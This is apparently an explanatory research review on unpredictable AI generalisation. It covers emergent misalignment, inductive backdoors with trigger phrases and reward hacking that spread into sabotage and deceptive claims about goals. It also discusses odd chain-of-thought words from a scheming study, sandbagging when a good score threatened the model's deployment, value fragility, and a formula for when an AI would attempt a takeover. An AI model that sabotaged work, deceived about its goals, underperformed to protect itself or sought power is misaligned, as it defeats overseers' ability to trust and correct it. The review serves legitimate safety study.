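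The researchers changed one thing at a time to find the cause. Training on secure code did not have this effect, and training on insecure code that users had asked for mostly didn't either. When every insecure example came with a trigger phrase, the model misbehaved if a question contained the phrase and hardly ever otherwise.

The effect is better established than the rate at which it occurs. A commenter on *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, a post about a follow-up study, objects that the striking figures come from hand-picked questions or from questions that resemble the training data. The rate was much lower on a larger set of questions that the researchers had fixed in advance. Evans, who led the original work, says in the 80,000 Hours interview *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning* that repeated training runs on the same data produce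 models that differ in how misaligned they are. He adds that a model that sabotages its users even 5 per cent of the time is unacceptable.

Experts had not predicted the result. Before publishing it, the team asked researchers to rate how surprising each item on a long list of possible findings would be. The researchers rated the real ones highly surprising. When readers later claimed to have expected the result, Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *On Emergent Misalignment* that most of them were misreporting what they had thought. The survey was small, but it is better evidence than later recollections because people answered it before they knew the result.

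However, the pattern was one that people recognize. When asked which historical figures it would invite to dinner, the model named several leading Nazis and gave detailed reasons for each. When researchers at OpenAI repeated the experiment with a model that writes out its reasoning, it sometimes wrote that it should adopt a "bad boy persona". *Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned* reports that GPT-4o, used as a judge, rated the altered model's answers as far more likely than its own to come from a human. The post concludes that the training had removed the assistant's polish and had not given it evil aims. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the model's detailed reasons for inviting Nazis, but the behaviour is very human on either reading.

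Evans suggests a partial explanation for this. An assistant that sabotages Python code but is otherwise kind and honest would be a very odd character, and human writing contains few like it. A generally malicious assistant is much more familiar, so training arrives at it more easily. This would be a bias towards simpler characters, in line with the persona selection model. He also thinks weaker models may have shown less of the effect partly because they are less able to infer malice from the examples, which requires noticing that the code is unsafe, that the user didn't ask for unsafe code and that nobody has warned them.

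### Old bird names and ninety harmless facts

In December 2025, Betley, Jorio Cocola and colleagues published *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, which showed that a model can generalise in unexpected ways even when its training examples contain nothing bad. They trained GPT-4.1 to name birds using 208 names, many now out of date, from a nineteenth-century book. The model then behaved as if it were living in the nineteenth century in roughly 60 per cent of its answers to questions unrelated to birds. For example, it mentioned the electric telegraph when asked about recent inventions. Models trained on modern bird names did not do this.

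They also wrote 90 questions and answers giving personal details that matched Hitler's biography, such as a fondness for Wagner. Each detail was harmless and true of many other people. A model trained on all 90 answers took on the role of Hitler and became broadly misaligned.

In a third experiment, they trained a model to have the goals of the Terminator in the later films, in which he protects people. When the prompt gave the year as 1984, the year of the first film, the model adopted the goals of the killer Terminator in that film, even though none of its training examples showed those goals.

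Evans and his colleagues had presumably foreseen these results at least in part, since they chose to collect ninety facts about Hitler. They had learned from emergent misalignment to ask what sort of character would give the answers in a dataset. Someone asking this about the bird names may well think of a Victorian naturalist. But they still can't tell whether training will make the model take on that character or merely teach it some old names, or how often the character will appear. In one of the paper's experiments, the outcome depended on chance. The model was trained to imitate whichever US president a code in the prompt stood for. Some copies also imitated the right president when given codes for presidents left out of training, but others, trained with different random seeds, never did.

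### From cheating on tests to sabotage

Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic used more realistic training than insecure code or ninety facts about Hitler in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task. The researchers gave a model documents that described ways to cheat on programming tasks. They then trained it by reinforcement learning in programming environments that Anthropic had used for its real models and that allowed cheating. One way to cheat was to make the test program quit early with a signal that meant success.

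As the model learned to cheat, it got worse on every measure of misalignment the researchers used, though nothing in the training rewarded this. When they asked it to help with research on detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12 per cent of the time. When they asked about its goals, about half of its responses contained deceptive reasoning. According to Evans, it would reason that its real goal was to get as much reward as possible, that people would not like this, and that it should therefore claim to want to be helpful.

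Ordinary safety training with chat-style requests made the model behave well in conversation, but the model still misbehaved when it worked on longer tasks by itself. In the most informative control, the model was told during training that cheating was allowed. It cheated just as much, but most of the other misbehaviour never appeared. As with the insecure code, whether the misbehaviour spread depended on what the act implied about whoever performed it.

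MacDiarmid and colleagues were looking for emergent misalignment but still described its spread as surprising. Most of what they found fits the stereotype of a petty cheat who becomes a criminal. Wanting reward above everything else is stranger, though stories about AI have made that familiar too.

Similar effects have occurred by accident. AI companies train some models to answer every request so that they can measure the worst a model could do. Evans says that Anthropic's models of this kind turned out to have malicious tendencies that nobody intended. Ye and colleagues mention that Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.7 on a set of business examples and later found that these had made it less honest.

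### How well people and models forecast

In 2026, several groups measured how well anyone can predict such effects. Ye and colleagues built an automatic search for datasets that look ordinary but change a model's behaviour in unexpected ways. The search found 6,575 such datasets, each with about 150 requests and answers. One consists of everyday questions unrelated to distress, but a model trained on it responds to criticism with repeated apologies.

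Machine learning researchers looked at a selection of 64 of these datasets and tried to identify which of eight behaviours each one caused. The 21 who passed an attention check were right 63 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.6 Sol was right 86 per cent of the time. Random guessing would have scored 50 per cent, because many datasets caused several of the behaviours and any of them counted as correct. When only the behaviour that the search had aimed for counted, the researchers scored 21 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol 57 per cent, while random guessing would have scored 12.5 per cent.

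The model's score of 86 per cent overstates its skill. When it missed the intended behaviour, it usually answered that the dataset made models resist shutdown, which was true of 67 per cent of the datasets. A person who gave that answer every time would have done slightly better than the researchers. The search had also favoured effects that are hard to guess, so researchers would presumably do better with ordinary training data.

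*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of over 5,000 questions about whether training a given model on a given dataset would clearly increase a given fault, such as flattery or deception. Leading models did poorly when simply asked for a probability. On a test set where half the answers were yes, GPT-5.6 Sol was right 48.8 per cent of the time and Claude Fable 5 51.0 per cent. Choosing which of eight behaviours a dataset points towards is evidently easier than judging whether it will change a particular model enough to matter.

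Chen and colleagues did much better with a simple statistical formula. It combined an AI's ratings of how strongly and how broadly the data encouraged misbehaviour with how common the fault was in other training runs and how often the model already showed it. The formula was right 69.7 per cent of the time on new datasets and on models stronger than any used to fit it. GPT-5.6 Sol had forecast poorly on the same models and data, so the unpredictability shrank here because the forecasting improved. However, the test measured faults with multiple-choice questions, and the researchers warn that the results may not match what models do in open conversation.

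In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) trained three models to show more of one trait, such as cooperation or narcissism, and measured how 23 other traits changed. They compared several ways of forecasting these changes, scoring each on how well it ranked them from largest decrease to largest increase. A score of 1 means the ranking was entirely correct, and 0 means the forecasts were no help.

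| Basis of the forecast | Rank correlation with the actual changes |
|---|---|
| The same training on the other models | 0.71 |
| Telling the same model to show the trait, without training | 0.58 |
| The average effect of training the same model on other traits | 0.58 |
| Claude Opus 5.5's judgement | 0.35 |
| How the traits go together in people | 0.32 |
| The model's prediction about itself | 0.24 |

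The best forecasts came from experiments on similar systems. Even the average effect of training on other traits, regardless of the trait being trained, predicted the changes better than Claude's reasoning did. Much of the change in one model was a general shift back towards how it was before post-training. Human psychology helped a little in predicting the changes, so the pattern is partly human. But predictions based on it had the wrong direction in some important cases. For example, training a model to be more cooperative made it less caring towards the user and more likely to comply with harmful requests.

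The names of traits and values are generally a poor guide to how training on one will affect another. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, trained models on 49 values, one at a time, and measured the effect on 66. The similarity of two values' written descriptions hardly predicted whether training on one would strengthen the other (correlation 0.05). The similarity of the model's internal activity when it acted on each value was a better predictor (correlation 0.45). Two values that people consider closely related may therefore have very different representations in the model, and vice versa.

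Forecasts are most accurate when part of the result is already known. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained five models to give unsafe advice on one subject, such as medicine, and measured how often they gave unsafe advice on another, such as do-it-yourself repairs. If *p* is the rate on the first subject and *q* the rate on the second, then approximately

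Φ<sup>−1</sup>(*q*) = α + β · Φ<sup>−1</sup>(*p*)

Here Φ<sup>−1</sup> is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, and α and β are constants for each pair of subjects. Suppose α is −0.5 and β is 0.8. A model that gives unsafe answers to 50 per cent of the medical questions will give them to about 31 per cent of the repair questions, and a model that gives them to 84 per cent of the medical questions will give them to about 62 per cent of the repair questions.

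Models of different makes and sizes fell close to the same line. When Mukherjee and colleagues left one model out and predicted its results from the others, the line typically accounted for 67 per cent of the variation in unsafe advice and 94 per cent in flattery. A developer can therefore estimate how far a known fault will spread to a subject that others have already tested. But somebody must first train several models and measure the fault in both subjects, so developers cannot use this method to predict faults in subjects nobody has thought to test, such as a coding model's choice of dinner guests.

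## Whether the four kinds are independent

The coding model that said it would invite Nazis to a dinner party surprised the people who trained it, but its concepts and apparent values were human. Unpredictable extrapolation can therefore occur without alien concepts or values. Looking at particular cases is the easiest way to check whether the other kinds can also occur alone.

The table shows where each case departs from human choice. The last column shows whether people who already knew about the departures in the other columns would still find the behaviour hard to predict.

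| Case | Alien concept | Alien terminal value | Alien sensitivity | Still hard to forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paperclip maximizer that people understand well | no | yes | no | no |
| Image classifier that takes an altered gorilla for a school bus | disputed | no | yes | sometimes |
| AlphaZero, with chess concepts that grandmasters lacked | yes | no | possibly | its moves, but not its results |
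| Person who gives up everything to collect bus tickets | no | no | no | no |
| Assistant that goes by schmonesty | yes | no | no | no |
| Assistant that wants full stops | no | yes | no | no |
| Assistant that lies after a double space | no | no | yes | no |
| Assistant that might lie to prevent a disaster | no | no | no | yes |

The classifier might have a "school bus" category that, unlike any human category, includes some altered gorillas, or it might have the usual category and misapply it. AlphaZero gets a "no" for values because all its plans serve a win or a draw. It gets a "possibly" because Schut and colleagues mention a finding that small perturbations may mislead it.

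The ticket collector's value can't be alien, however odd it is, because a human holds it. If someone came to want a galaxy full of paperclips for its own sake, the maximizer's value would stop being alien, even though the machine would be unchanged and just as dangerous.

### The kinds two at a time

Alien concepts and alien terminal values can occur separately. AlphaZero has the first without the second, and the paperclip maximizer is the reverse case. But an AI that values something for its own sake must have both if only an alien concept picks that thing out. The assistant in the table uses schmonesty only to keep customers well informed. If it wanted to be schmonest for its own sake, it would also have an alien terminal value, because no human values schmonesty.

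Sensitivities are harder to separate from concepts and values. The test that compares two inputs people treat as the same case would also detect the assistant that wants full stops, since it might lie to a customer who ends every message with a full stop and be truthful to a customer who never does. The test could also detect schmonesty, if a question about colours let the assistant put a harmless remark between two misleading ones.

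Alien sensitivity is a separate kind only if it means a reaction that the system's concepts and values don't explain. The double-space assistant has such a reaction, because nothing it wants gives it a reason to lie after two spaces, so a sensitivity can be alien even when the system's concepts and values are not. The other two assistants have no such reaction, which shows that concepts and values can each be alien without an alien sensitivity.

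In all three cases, the assistant is easy to predict once people know its quirk. Even an AI with a concept that no human could learn would be predictable in some ways. For example, spectators who can't follow AlphaZero's plans can still predict that it will win. Unpredictability can also occur without any of the other kinds, as with the assistant that might lie to prevent a disaster.

In practice, though, people rarely know about these departures in advance, and when they don't, alien concepts and sensitivities make behaviour harder to forecast. Carlsmith accepts this, writing that we would be more confident that a program would get any given picture right if we knew it classified cats just as people do. He adds that a long record of correct answers on varied pictures could also give us confidence.

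An alien value can also stay hidden until new options appear. Once people had condoms, it became clear that wanting sex is not the same as wanting children. Similarly, someone who knew only what early humans ate would have had trouble guessing that their descendants would love ice cream, which is sweet, fatty and frozen. Suppose the company gives the assistant that wants full stops a new tool, which offers customers ready-made replies to send with one click. The assistant can now collect full stops without answering anyone's question. Its value has not changed, but the company learns of it only through behaviour that nobody expected.

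### Is alien-ness just a failure to generalize?

The four kinds might all be the same thing if every alien motive shows up as unwanted behaviour on some new input. Carlsmith comes close to this view when he writes that alien-ness is "centrally, just, a failure of non-adversarial generalization". His claim leaves aside faulty evaluation and systems that deceive their testers (hence "non-adversarial").

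The assistant with schmonesty, the one with the taste for full stops and the one with the double-space habit behave differently from an honest assistant only on inputs outside the company's tests. If one of them behaved like the honest one on every input, nobody could detect its alien motive by watching it, and the motive could do no harm. Carlsmith thinks that good enough tests would usually expose such motives. He suggests that someone who had tested early humans in varied situations could have shown quite clearly that they did not value reproduction for its own sake.

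The claim fits his advice to compare a system's overall behaviour, not its circuits, with a more human-like alternative. This advice seems right, since otherwise a pocket calculator would have an alien concept of addition because it works in binary. But he concedes in a footnote that the human-like alternative isn't always well defined, since people disagree about what counts as honest or helpful.

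But systems that behave the same way can still differ in ways that matter later. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares small networks that each draw a single picture. Each network takes in the position of a point and outputs its colour, so the picture shows the network's response to every possible input. One network, which drew a skull, came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by picking the ones they liked. The researchers trained a second network in the usual way to draw exactly the same skull.

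The two networks behaved identically but were very different inside. The bred network came close to handling each regularity of the picture in one place. The trained one had split the same regularities into many redundant pieces and tangled them together, which Kumar and colleagues compare to "spaghetti code". When they varied the strength of single connections, networks like the bred one were far better at producing sensible variations of a picture. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes such pairs of representations in general as "equivalent observationally while disagreeing interventionally".

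Developers routinely intervene on their models by training them further. According to *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), networks with the tidier organization retain more of what they have learned when they learn something new. Two assistants that behave alike today could therefore behave differently after the same update. The skull networks are toy models, and nobody has shown this for the motives of a language model. Carlsmith could also reply that the difference would again appear in behaviour, once the assistants had been updated. His standard can accommodate the example only if it covers what a system would do after further training as well as what it does now.

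A more serious objection is that alien-ness and failed generalization can each occur without the other. Suppose a firm deliberately builds a paperclip maximizer. The machine does what the firm intended in every new situation, so nothing has failed to generalize, but its terminal value is still alien. A reader who replied to Carlsmith similarly argued that if an AI wants only reward, it is unsurprising that it works well while it can't escape its controls and escapes once it is clever enough. The reader concluded that we should think about what such a system aims at rather than how its behaviour generalizes.

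Failures of generalization need not be alien. Some are only losses of skill, and others are human failings, as when an assistant covers up a customer's fraud out of misplaced loyalty. Unpredictable behavior also need not be a failure. The assistant that might lie to prevent a disaster may do what its developers would have wanted, though nobody could have predicted that it would.

Two systems can also behave alike on every realistic input for different reasons. Immanuel Kant described a shopkeeper who never overcharges inexperienced customers because honesty is good for business. As long as it is, he will act just like a shopkeeper who cares about fairness. Similarly, the assistant that wants full stops could answer truthfully for years if truthful answers always earned it the most full stops. Carlsmith says that what matters is whether a system diverges in practice, and in catastrophic ways.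 That is a sensible standard for safety, but wanting full stops would still not be a human motive, even if the assistant's behaviour never diverged.

Carlsmith's "centrally" allows for such exceptions. His claim describes well how alien motives would usually come to light in systems that developers had trained to be helpful, but it is less useful for finding the cause of a particular failure. Suppose the company catches its assistant in one lie about a kettle. The cause might be schmonesty, a wish for full stops, or a double space, and each would lead to further lies in different places. To find out which it was, the company would have to change one thing at a time. It could remove the remark about colour, make the truthful answer lead to more full stops, or delete the extra space.

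### Reading the strange transcripts

The passages about "disclaim marinade" that gave Carlsmith a sense of a strange mind are a similar but harder case. They come from a study of training against scheming, published in September 2025 by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception. In the thoughts it wrote out before answering, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 used words such as "illusions", "overshadow" and "vantage" far more often than people do. These words might be a sign of any of the four kinds, or of none.

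If o3 is using alien concepts, the odd words should have stable meanings that ordinary English lacks. In *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought*, 1a3orn (2025) writes that if such words formed a useful new language, their frequencies should follow the Zipf–Mandelbrot law, a pattern that human languages share, and deleting them should make the model much worse at its tasks.

The evidence on whether these words have meaning is mixed. According to The Decoder, "watchers" often stood for human overseers, while the meaning of "illusions" and "overshadow" kept shifting. Bronson Schoen, who led the study at Apollo, estimates that the model's use of such words makes sense about a third of the time (*RL's a Hell of a Drug*, an interview on the Cognitive Revolution podcast). His team had hoped to compile a dictionary but found that the meanings depended too much on context. One explanation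 of how the words could have meaning is that they are a shorthand that models develop because training rewards brevity. *Some evidence against the idea strange CoT stems from incentives to compress* describes a small informal experiment that counts against this explanation.

An alien sensitivity would mean that the words push the model towards one choice or another regardless of their meaning. Researchers could test this by inserting "marinade" into the model's reasoning about an unrelated task and checking whether it cheats more often than when they insert another stray word. Schoen says that "illusions" appears constantly in some test environments, while "marinade" is more common in others. This could be because the model reacts to trivial features of the environment, or because its vocabulary varies with the subject.

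If the transcripts are a sign of unpredictable extrapolation, informed readers who see the first half of one should predict the model's next action only slightly better than chance. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo, read out a passage that included "But we may produce disclaim vantage" and asked whether the model had schemed. The interviewer joked that it all sounded fine to him. A proper test would compare readers' predictions from these transcripts with their predictions from transcripts in plain English, since the model's choice may be hard to predict even when the wording is clear.

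Alternatively, the odd words may show nothing about motives. Reinforcement learning makes everything in a successful attempt slightly more likely, including words that didn't help. If the model happened to repeat "illusions" after some good reasoning, training would reinforce both. 1a3orn compares this to an athlete who keeps wearing the red socks he won in. A related explanation is that the words are filler that helps the model get unstuck. In one transcript, o3 repeated "vantage" and "disclaim" more than ten times, wrote that it was going insane, and then returned to the question.

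Several findings favour this kind of explanation. Schoen says that the words become more common as a model is trained to be more capable, and that they appear even more often on difficult science questions than in alignment tests. In a comment on 1a3orn's post, he also quotes a report in which Meta found that gibberish can increase late in training after some attempts containing it succeed.

Schoen and another commenter, Jozdien, suspect that the words are leftovers that have become slightly useful, perhaps because each one gives the model another step of computation. If so, deleting them should make the model perform slightly worse. Jozdien points out that even this test would be hard to interpret, because removing words the model normally uses puts it in an unfamiliar situation, which could itself harm performance.

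Finally, an alien terminal value need not affect a model's vocabulary, since the model could plan for a strange goal in plain English. A wish to hide its thoughts would affect it, though that would be a familiar motive. If the model were hiding its thoughts, the odd words should be most common where people are likely to be checking for misconduct. By 1a3orn's count, however, "marinade" was 8,344 times as frequent as in normal human text when o3 worked on science puzzles, and only 6,943 times as frequent when it worked on alignment puzzles.

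Evidence of what a model values has to come from its choices. When Schoen's team studied why a model deliberately did badly on tests, its written reasoning was little help, because in more than half of the cases it gave five or more reasons. So the researchers varied what a good score would threaten. The model did badly on purpose only when a good score threatened its own deployment or capabilities. This suggests something like self-preservation, which is not an alien motive, and the researchers could find it without knowing what "marinade" means.

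## The case that alien terminal values are the main danger

Yudkowsky and Soares cite many kinds of strange behaviour, but their prediction of extinction depends mostly on what AIs will want for its own sake. In the second and third steps of their argument, a superintelligence creates the world it most prefers, which is worthless by human standards. Odd concepts and sensitivities matter to this argument mainly as signs that training does not give AIs the goals developers intend. The older version, in which an AI differs from people in a single value, is easier to examine because it separates the effect of hard optimization from the question of how strange AIs are.

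### The fragility of value

In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky claimed that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals that shape it inherit human morals reliably and in detail. He imagined minds that have nearly all of human value but lack one part. A mind without boredom finds the best possible experience and replays it until the end of time. Another mind wants the feelings that people enjoy but doesn't care whether they correspond to anything real, so it feels that it has helped a friend when it has no friends. A third makes real discoveries but neither values conscious experience nor has any, so nobody enjoys them. Yudkowsky wasn't sure that this last mind is possible. He also said that losing some single parts of human value would destroy all value, but that this isn't true of every part.

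Yudkowsky rejects the common reply that any intelligent being would get bored, or would see that endless repetition is a mistake. He argues that human boredom is just one solution to the practical problem of how long to keep trying new things before settling on the best one found so far. An agent with a different goal would explore only as long as exploring served that goal. It also wouldn't correct its goal, because by the standard of that goal nothing would be wrong. In *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, a page of their book's supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares list the belief that a superintelligent AI would surely have human-like desires as one of the most common arguments for rushing to build one.

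Yudkowsky had no objection to an unfamiliar future and said he would welcome a galaxy of beings whose pleasures he couldn't begin to understand. But he thought such a galaxy would come about only if something that valued variety and experience worked to create it.

He now expects larger errors than these, in goals that look roughly right in training but are maximized by very different outcomes. Hard optimization can turn either kind of error into a disaster, for much the same reason.

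### Dividing a hundred units

Suppose someone has 100 units of resources to divide between two goods, *a* and *b*. The result is worth √(*ab*) to people, so it is worth nothing if either good is missing. The best division is 50 of each, which is worth 50. Now suppose an AI whose goal differs from the human one makes the division.

| What the AI maximizes | Its choice of *a* and *b* | Value left for people |
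|---|---|---|
| *a* | 100 and 0 | 0 |
| 0.9*a* + 0.1*b* | 100 and 0 | 0 |
| 0.51*a* + 0.49*b* | 100 and 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 ln *a* + 0.1 ln *b* | 90 and 10 | 30 |
| 0.51 ln *a* + 0.49 ln *b* | 51 and 49 | just under 50 |

The second and third AIs do value *b*, but they produce none of it because they always value another unit of *a* more than another unit of *b*. With the logarithmic goals, each further unit of *a* adds less value than the one before, so at some point another unit of *b* adds more than another unit of *a*.

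A logarithmic goal with equal weights would rank every division as people do, so the last two AIs have only their weights wrong. The linear AIs make a different mistake by treating two goods that people need together as substitutes. Correcting their weights would not fix this, because an AI that maximized 0.5*a* + 0.5*b* would be indifferent between all the divisions, including 100 and 0.

The third AI could easily pass a test if its developers looked only at divisions in which *a* was between 40 and 60, where its goal differs from human value by at most about 1.2. At 100 and 0, the difference is 51. An AI with this goal that started at 40 and 60 and could shift only ten units would move to 50 and 50, which is an improvement. Without that limit, it would go on to 100 and 0.

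If the AI's goal were within 1.2 of human value at every possible division, the division that maximized its goal could be at most 2.4 worse for people than the best one. So an error that is small everywhere does little harm. An error is dangerous when it is small where people have looked but large where the AI's goal is highest, and Yudkowsky now expects this kind of error.

Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, has said that when a system optimizes a function that depends on only some of the variables it controls, it will often set the others to extreme values, and people may care about one of those. Yudkowsky and Soares quote this remark in *If current AIs are mostly weird in extreme cases, what's the problem?* and add that extreme values are certain when the goal is linear and the possible choices form a region with straight edges. They think something similar tends to happen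 in other cases. Carlsmith calls both points "notably insufficient" as a defence of value fragility. The case of the logarithmic AIs partly supports him, because nobody has shown that a trained system's goals would be linear or close to it.

### When an incomplete goal is ruinous

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, identified conditions under which leaving something a person values out of an AI's goal must lead to a bad outcome. In their model, a robot acts for a person who values several features of the world and wants more of each, but the robot's goal includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so the robot cannot keep increasing every feature forever. If the world settles into a final state, every omitted feature ends up at its lowest possible level, because until then the robot can give up more of it to increase a feature its goal includes.

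This outcome need not be a disaster, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that it will be if two conditions hold. Roughly, the first is that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad. The second is that at least one feature the goal doesn't mention can fall far enough. The robot will then eventually push the person's wellbeing below any given level, whichever features its goal mentions.

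One example is a website that recommends posts. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the wellbeing of the community, and the total value is the sum of the four. The squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100. The designers put only revenue and engagement into the system's goal, since these are easier to measure. As the system pursues that goal, the total value rises at first, levels off and then falls below where it started. The same thing happens with any other pair of the four.

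How much the designers lose depends on how low the neglected features can go. The best possible total is 20, with 5 of each feature. If diversity and wellbeing cannot fall below zero, the system ends up with about 7.1 each of revenue and engagement. The total is then about 14.1, less than a third below the best possible. Losing *b* in the earlier example was worse because √(*ab*) is zero when *b* is zero. Value fragility therefore depends on how human values combine as well as on the AI's goal. Yudkowsky assumes that some human values work like *b*, so that a universe of discoveries with nobody to enjoy them is worth nothing. This assumption is plausible for consciousness but less so for something like music.

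An alien terminal value would be the extreme case, in which the AI's goal includes nothing that people care about, but a goal can also fail badly without being alien. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses an agent whose goal gives a small reward for something that is only a means, much as a miser values money for its own sake. Suppose that reaching the real aim earns 1,000 points but is followed by a wait of about 100 steps, for an average of about 10 points a step. If the faulty goal also gives 50 points for every step spent at an intermediate stage, the agent will stay there forever.

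### Would the AI's favourite world be worthless?

The first step of the argument, that AIs will have a tangle of alien drives, is uncertain because, as discussed earlier, models so far have mostly misbehaved in pursuit of goals that people recognize. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that even occasional weirdness shows that an AI isn't pursuing what was intended, and that this matters more as it gains options. Practically every choice would be extreme for a superintelligence, because its options would be so unlike those in its training. This is a reason to expect some divergence from what was intended, but it doesn't establish how much. An objection in *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a discussion of the book, is that Yudkowsky and Soares argue that current techniques will necessarily fail, when their reasons show at most that these techniques might fail.

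Even if the first step is true, the AI's favourite world could contain much of what people value, provided human values were one part of its goal. *On the fragility of values* makes this case for an AI that maximizes *W* + *U*, where *U* is a fully correct statement of human value and *W* is something else. On this view, values are fragile while being defined but fairly robust once they are part of the goal.

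How well this works depends on *W*. Suppose the AI divides its 100 units between *a*, *b* and paperclips, and maximizes √(*ab*) plus a fixed amount for each unit spent on paperclips. A unit split evenly between *a* and *b* adds 0.5. If a unit of paperclips adds 0.4, the AI makes no paperclips and people get everything they want, but if it adds 0.6, the AI makes only paperclips. If the value of further paperclips declined quickly enough, people would get a share in either case. Carlsmith accepts value fragility for the sake of argument, but he allows for this by excluding goals that give significant weight to something exactly right.

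He mentions other exceptions. An AI that mainly wanted to prevent suffering could achieve that without getting everything else right. An AI that cared how things went by other people's standards might leave room for them, though he takes seriously the worry that this kind of niceness is itself a narrow target.

A commenter on *On the fragility of values* points out that something can be abundant without being anyone's goal. Nobody is trying to maximize carbon dioxide, yet the modern world produces a lot of it. Happy people might similarly be a by-product of an AI pursuing some other goal. Yudkowsky and Soares think people are too inefficient for that, which seems right for a superintelligence that can replace human workers with something more efficient.

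### The same argument applied to people

If a slightly wrong goal ruins the future, other people's goals might ruin it as well. In the usual theoretical case for value fragility, as Carlsmith describes it, two similar goals may favor the same options within a limited range. An extreme optimizer searches a far larger range, where the goals diverge, so the best option under one goal may be no better than a random option under the other. This reasoning would apply to humans as well as AI, including two friends, or one person at twenty and at sixty.

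Carlsmith doesn't consider this a refutation. If the prediction about people is implausible, one should ask what makes AI different, and an obvious candidate is that AIs differ from people far more than people differ from one another. If the prediction is worrying, one should also worry about people with unlimited power.

The two-goods example suggests that some human differences matter more than others. Suppose one person wants to maximize √(*ab*) and another gives *a* a little more weight, maximizing 0.6 ln *a* + 0.4 ln *b*. The second person would choose 60 and 40, which is worth 49 to the first, out of a possible 50. However hard either of them optimized, the other would lose little. Differences over what is indispensable are more serious. Some philosophers hold that only pleasant experience matters, whatever causes it. Optimizing for this human value as hard as possible could produce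 the future of Yudkowsky's second imagined mind.

On the day the book came out, the economist Robin Hanson objected to its reasoning in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025), a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He argued that if nobody can predict what minds changed by training or natural selection will want, and most possible wants lead the powerful to kill the weak, then we should fear our own distant descendants too. He accepted that AIs might change faster, but thought that human culture also changes quickly and makes people's desires quite pliable.

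A commenter whom Hanson addresses as one of the book's writers replied on Overcoming Bias with an analogy. Most ways of banging iron together don't make an engine, the commenter argued, but engineers who know what they are doing can still improve an engine's design, while random changes to the blueprint will eventually ruin it. Hanson asked whether such informed changes would be easier to make in human descendants than in AIs, and said the book doesn't discuss this.

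Another reply to Hanson was that human societies tend to change in ways that people would endorse on reflection, while a superintelligence would start with goals unconnected to what people value and develop from there. That difference matters if it exists, but the reply assumes the first step of the argument, since an AI that had absorbed many human values from human writing would start much closer to us.

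People with odd values also rarely get the chance to impose them on everyone. Carlsmith notes that most discussions of value fragility imagine a single optimizer that nobody can check. Many people feel that a balance of power would reduce the danger, though he hasn't seen a very strong explanation of why.

### From an open-ended want to a takeover

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their book that an AI with a huge mix of preferences will probably have at least one that is open-ended, meaning it can never be fully satisfied. The AI could then always do slightly better with a little more matter and energy. It could take these from people without hating them, a point Yudkowsky had made years earlier to the economist Bryan Caplan. Caplan (2016) agreed at least that AIs are not automatically nice.

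An AI is likely to have at least one open-ended drive only if it has many drives. If each drive independently has a 1 per cent chance of being open-ended, the chance of at least one is 87 per cent for an AI with 200 drives and 5 per cent for an AI with five. Carlsmith sees no strong argument in the book for expecting many drives. He notes that some other worrying scenarios involve an AI with a single fixation, such as its own strange version of reward.

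An open-ended want can also be short-term. The assistant that wants full stops might want as many as possible in the present conversation. It would always want more, but it would have no use for a galaxy's resources. Carlsmith thinks the book has too little on how far into the future AIs will care about what happens.

He takes more seriously the possibility that developers will deliberately give AIs long-term goals, because customers will want systems that keep pursuing results for years. But he sees little commercial demand for an AI that wants to optimize every galaxy forever. An AI might also pursue a distant result only because it was instructed to, and stop when its instructions change.

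Suppose an AI does have some long-term ambition. It will still have other reasons for and against trying to seize power, and Carlsmith distinguishes four things that matter:

- its ambition, or how much it wants the power at stake
- its satisfaction with the best option that doesn't involve seizing power
- its inhibition, or aversion to the means it would have to use
- its failure aversion, or how much it wants to avoid the results of a failed attempt

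A simple inequality shows how these might combine. Let *S* be the value to the AI of a successful takeover, *F* the value of a failed one, *N* the value of its best other option, *I* the strength of its inhibition and *p* the chance of success. It attempts a takeover if

*p* · *S* + (1 − *p*) · *F* − *I* > *N*

Suppose *S* is 12, *F* is 0, *N* is 10 and *I* is 1. The AI would prefer a world it controlled, but it will try to take control only if its chance of success is above about 92 per cent. People can prevent the attempt by restricting its options until the chance falls below that. If its inhibition were 3 instead of 1, it wouldn't try even if success were certain.

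The usual answer is that almost nothing would deter a superintelligence from taking over. It would be nearly certain to succeed, so fear of failure would hardly matter. It would also have so many ways to take over that it could choose one its inhibitions didn't cover. An AI that refused to lie, for example, would look for a plan that required no lies. Once *p* is close to 1 and *I* is close to 0, even slight ambition is enough to motivate a takeover.

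Yudkowsky and Soares tell a story in which an AI releases a virus that seems mild but causes hundreds of rare cancers, knowing that people will turn to it for cures. As the review *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* in The Argument explains, the story illustrates their point that the most intelligent entity around would have many ways to win, including some that nobody has thought of. They don't predict this particular plan. An objection in *Contra Collier on IABIED* is that the AI in their story changes overnight, gaining a new ability and desire to escape. If capabilities grew more gradually, there could be a long period in which AIs were useful but takeover remained risky, and Carlsmith's other three factors would matter a great deal.

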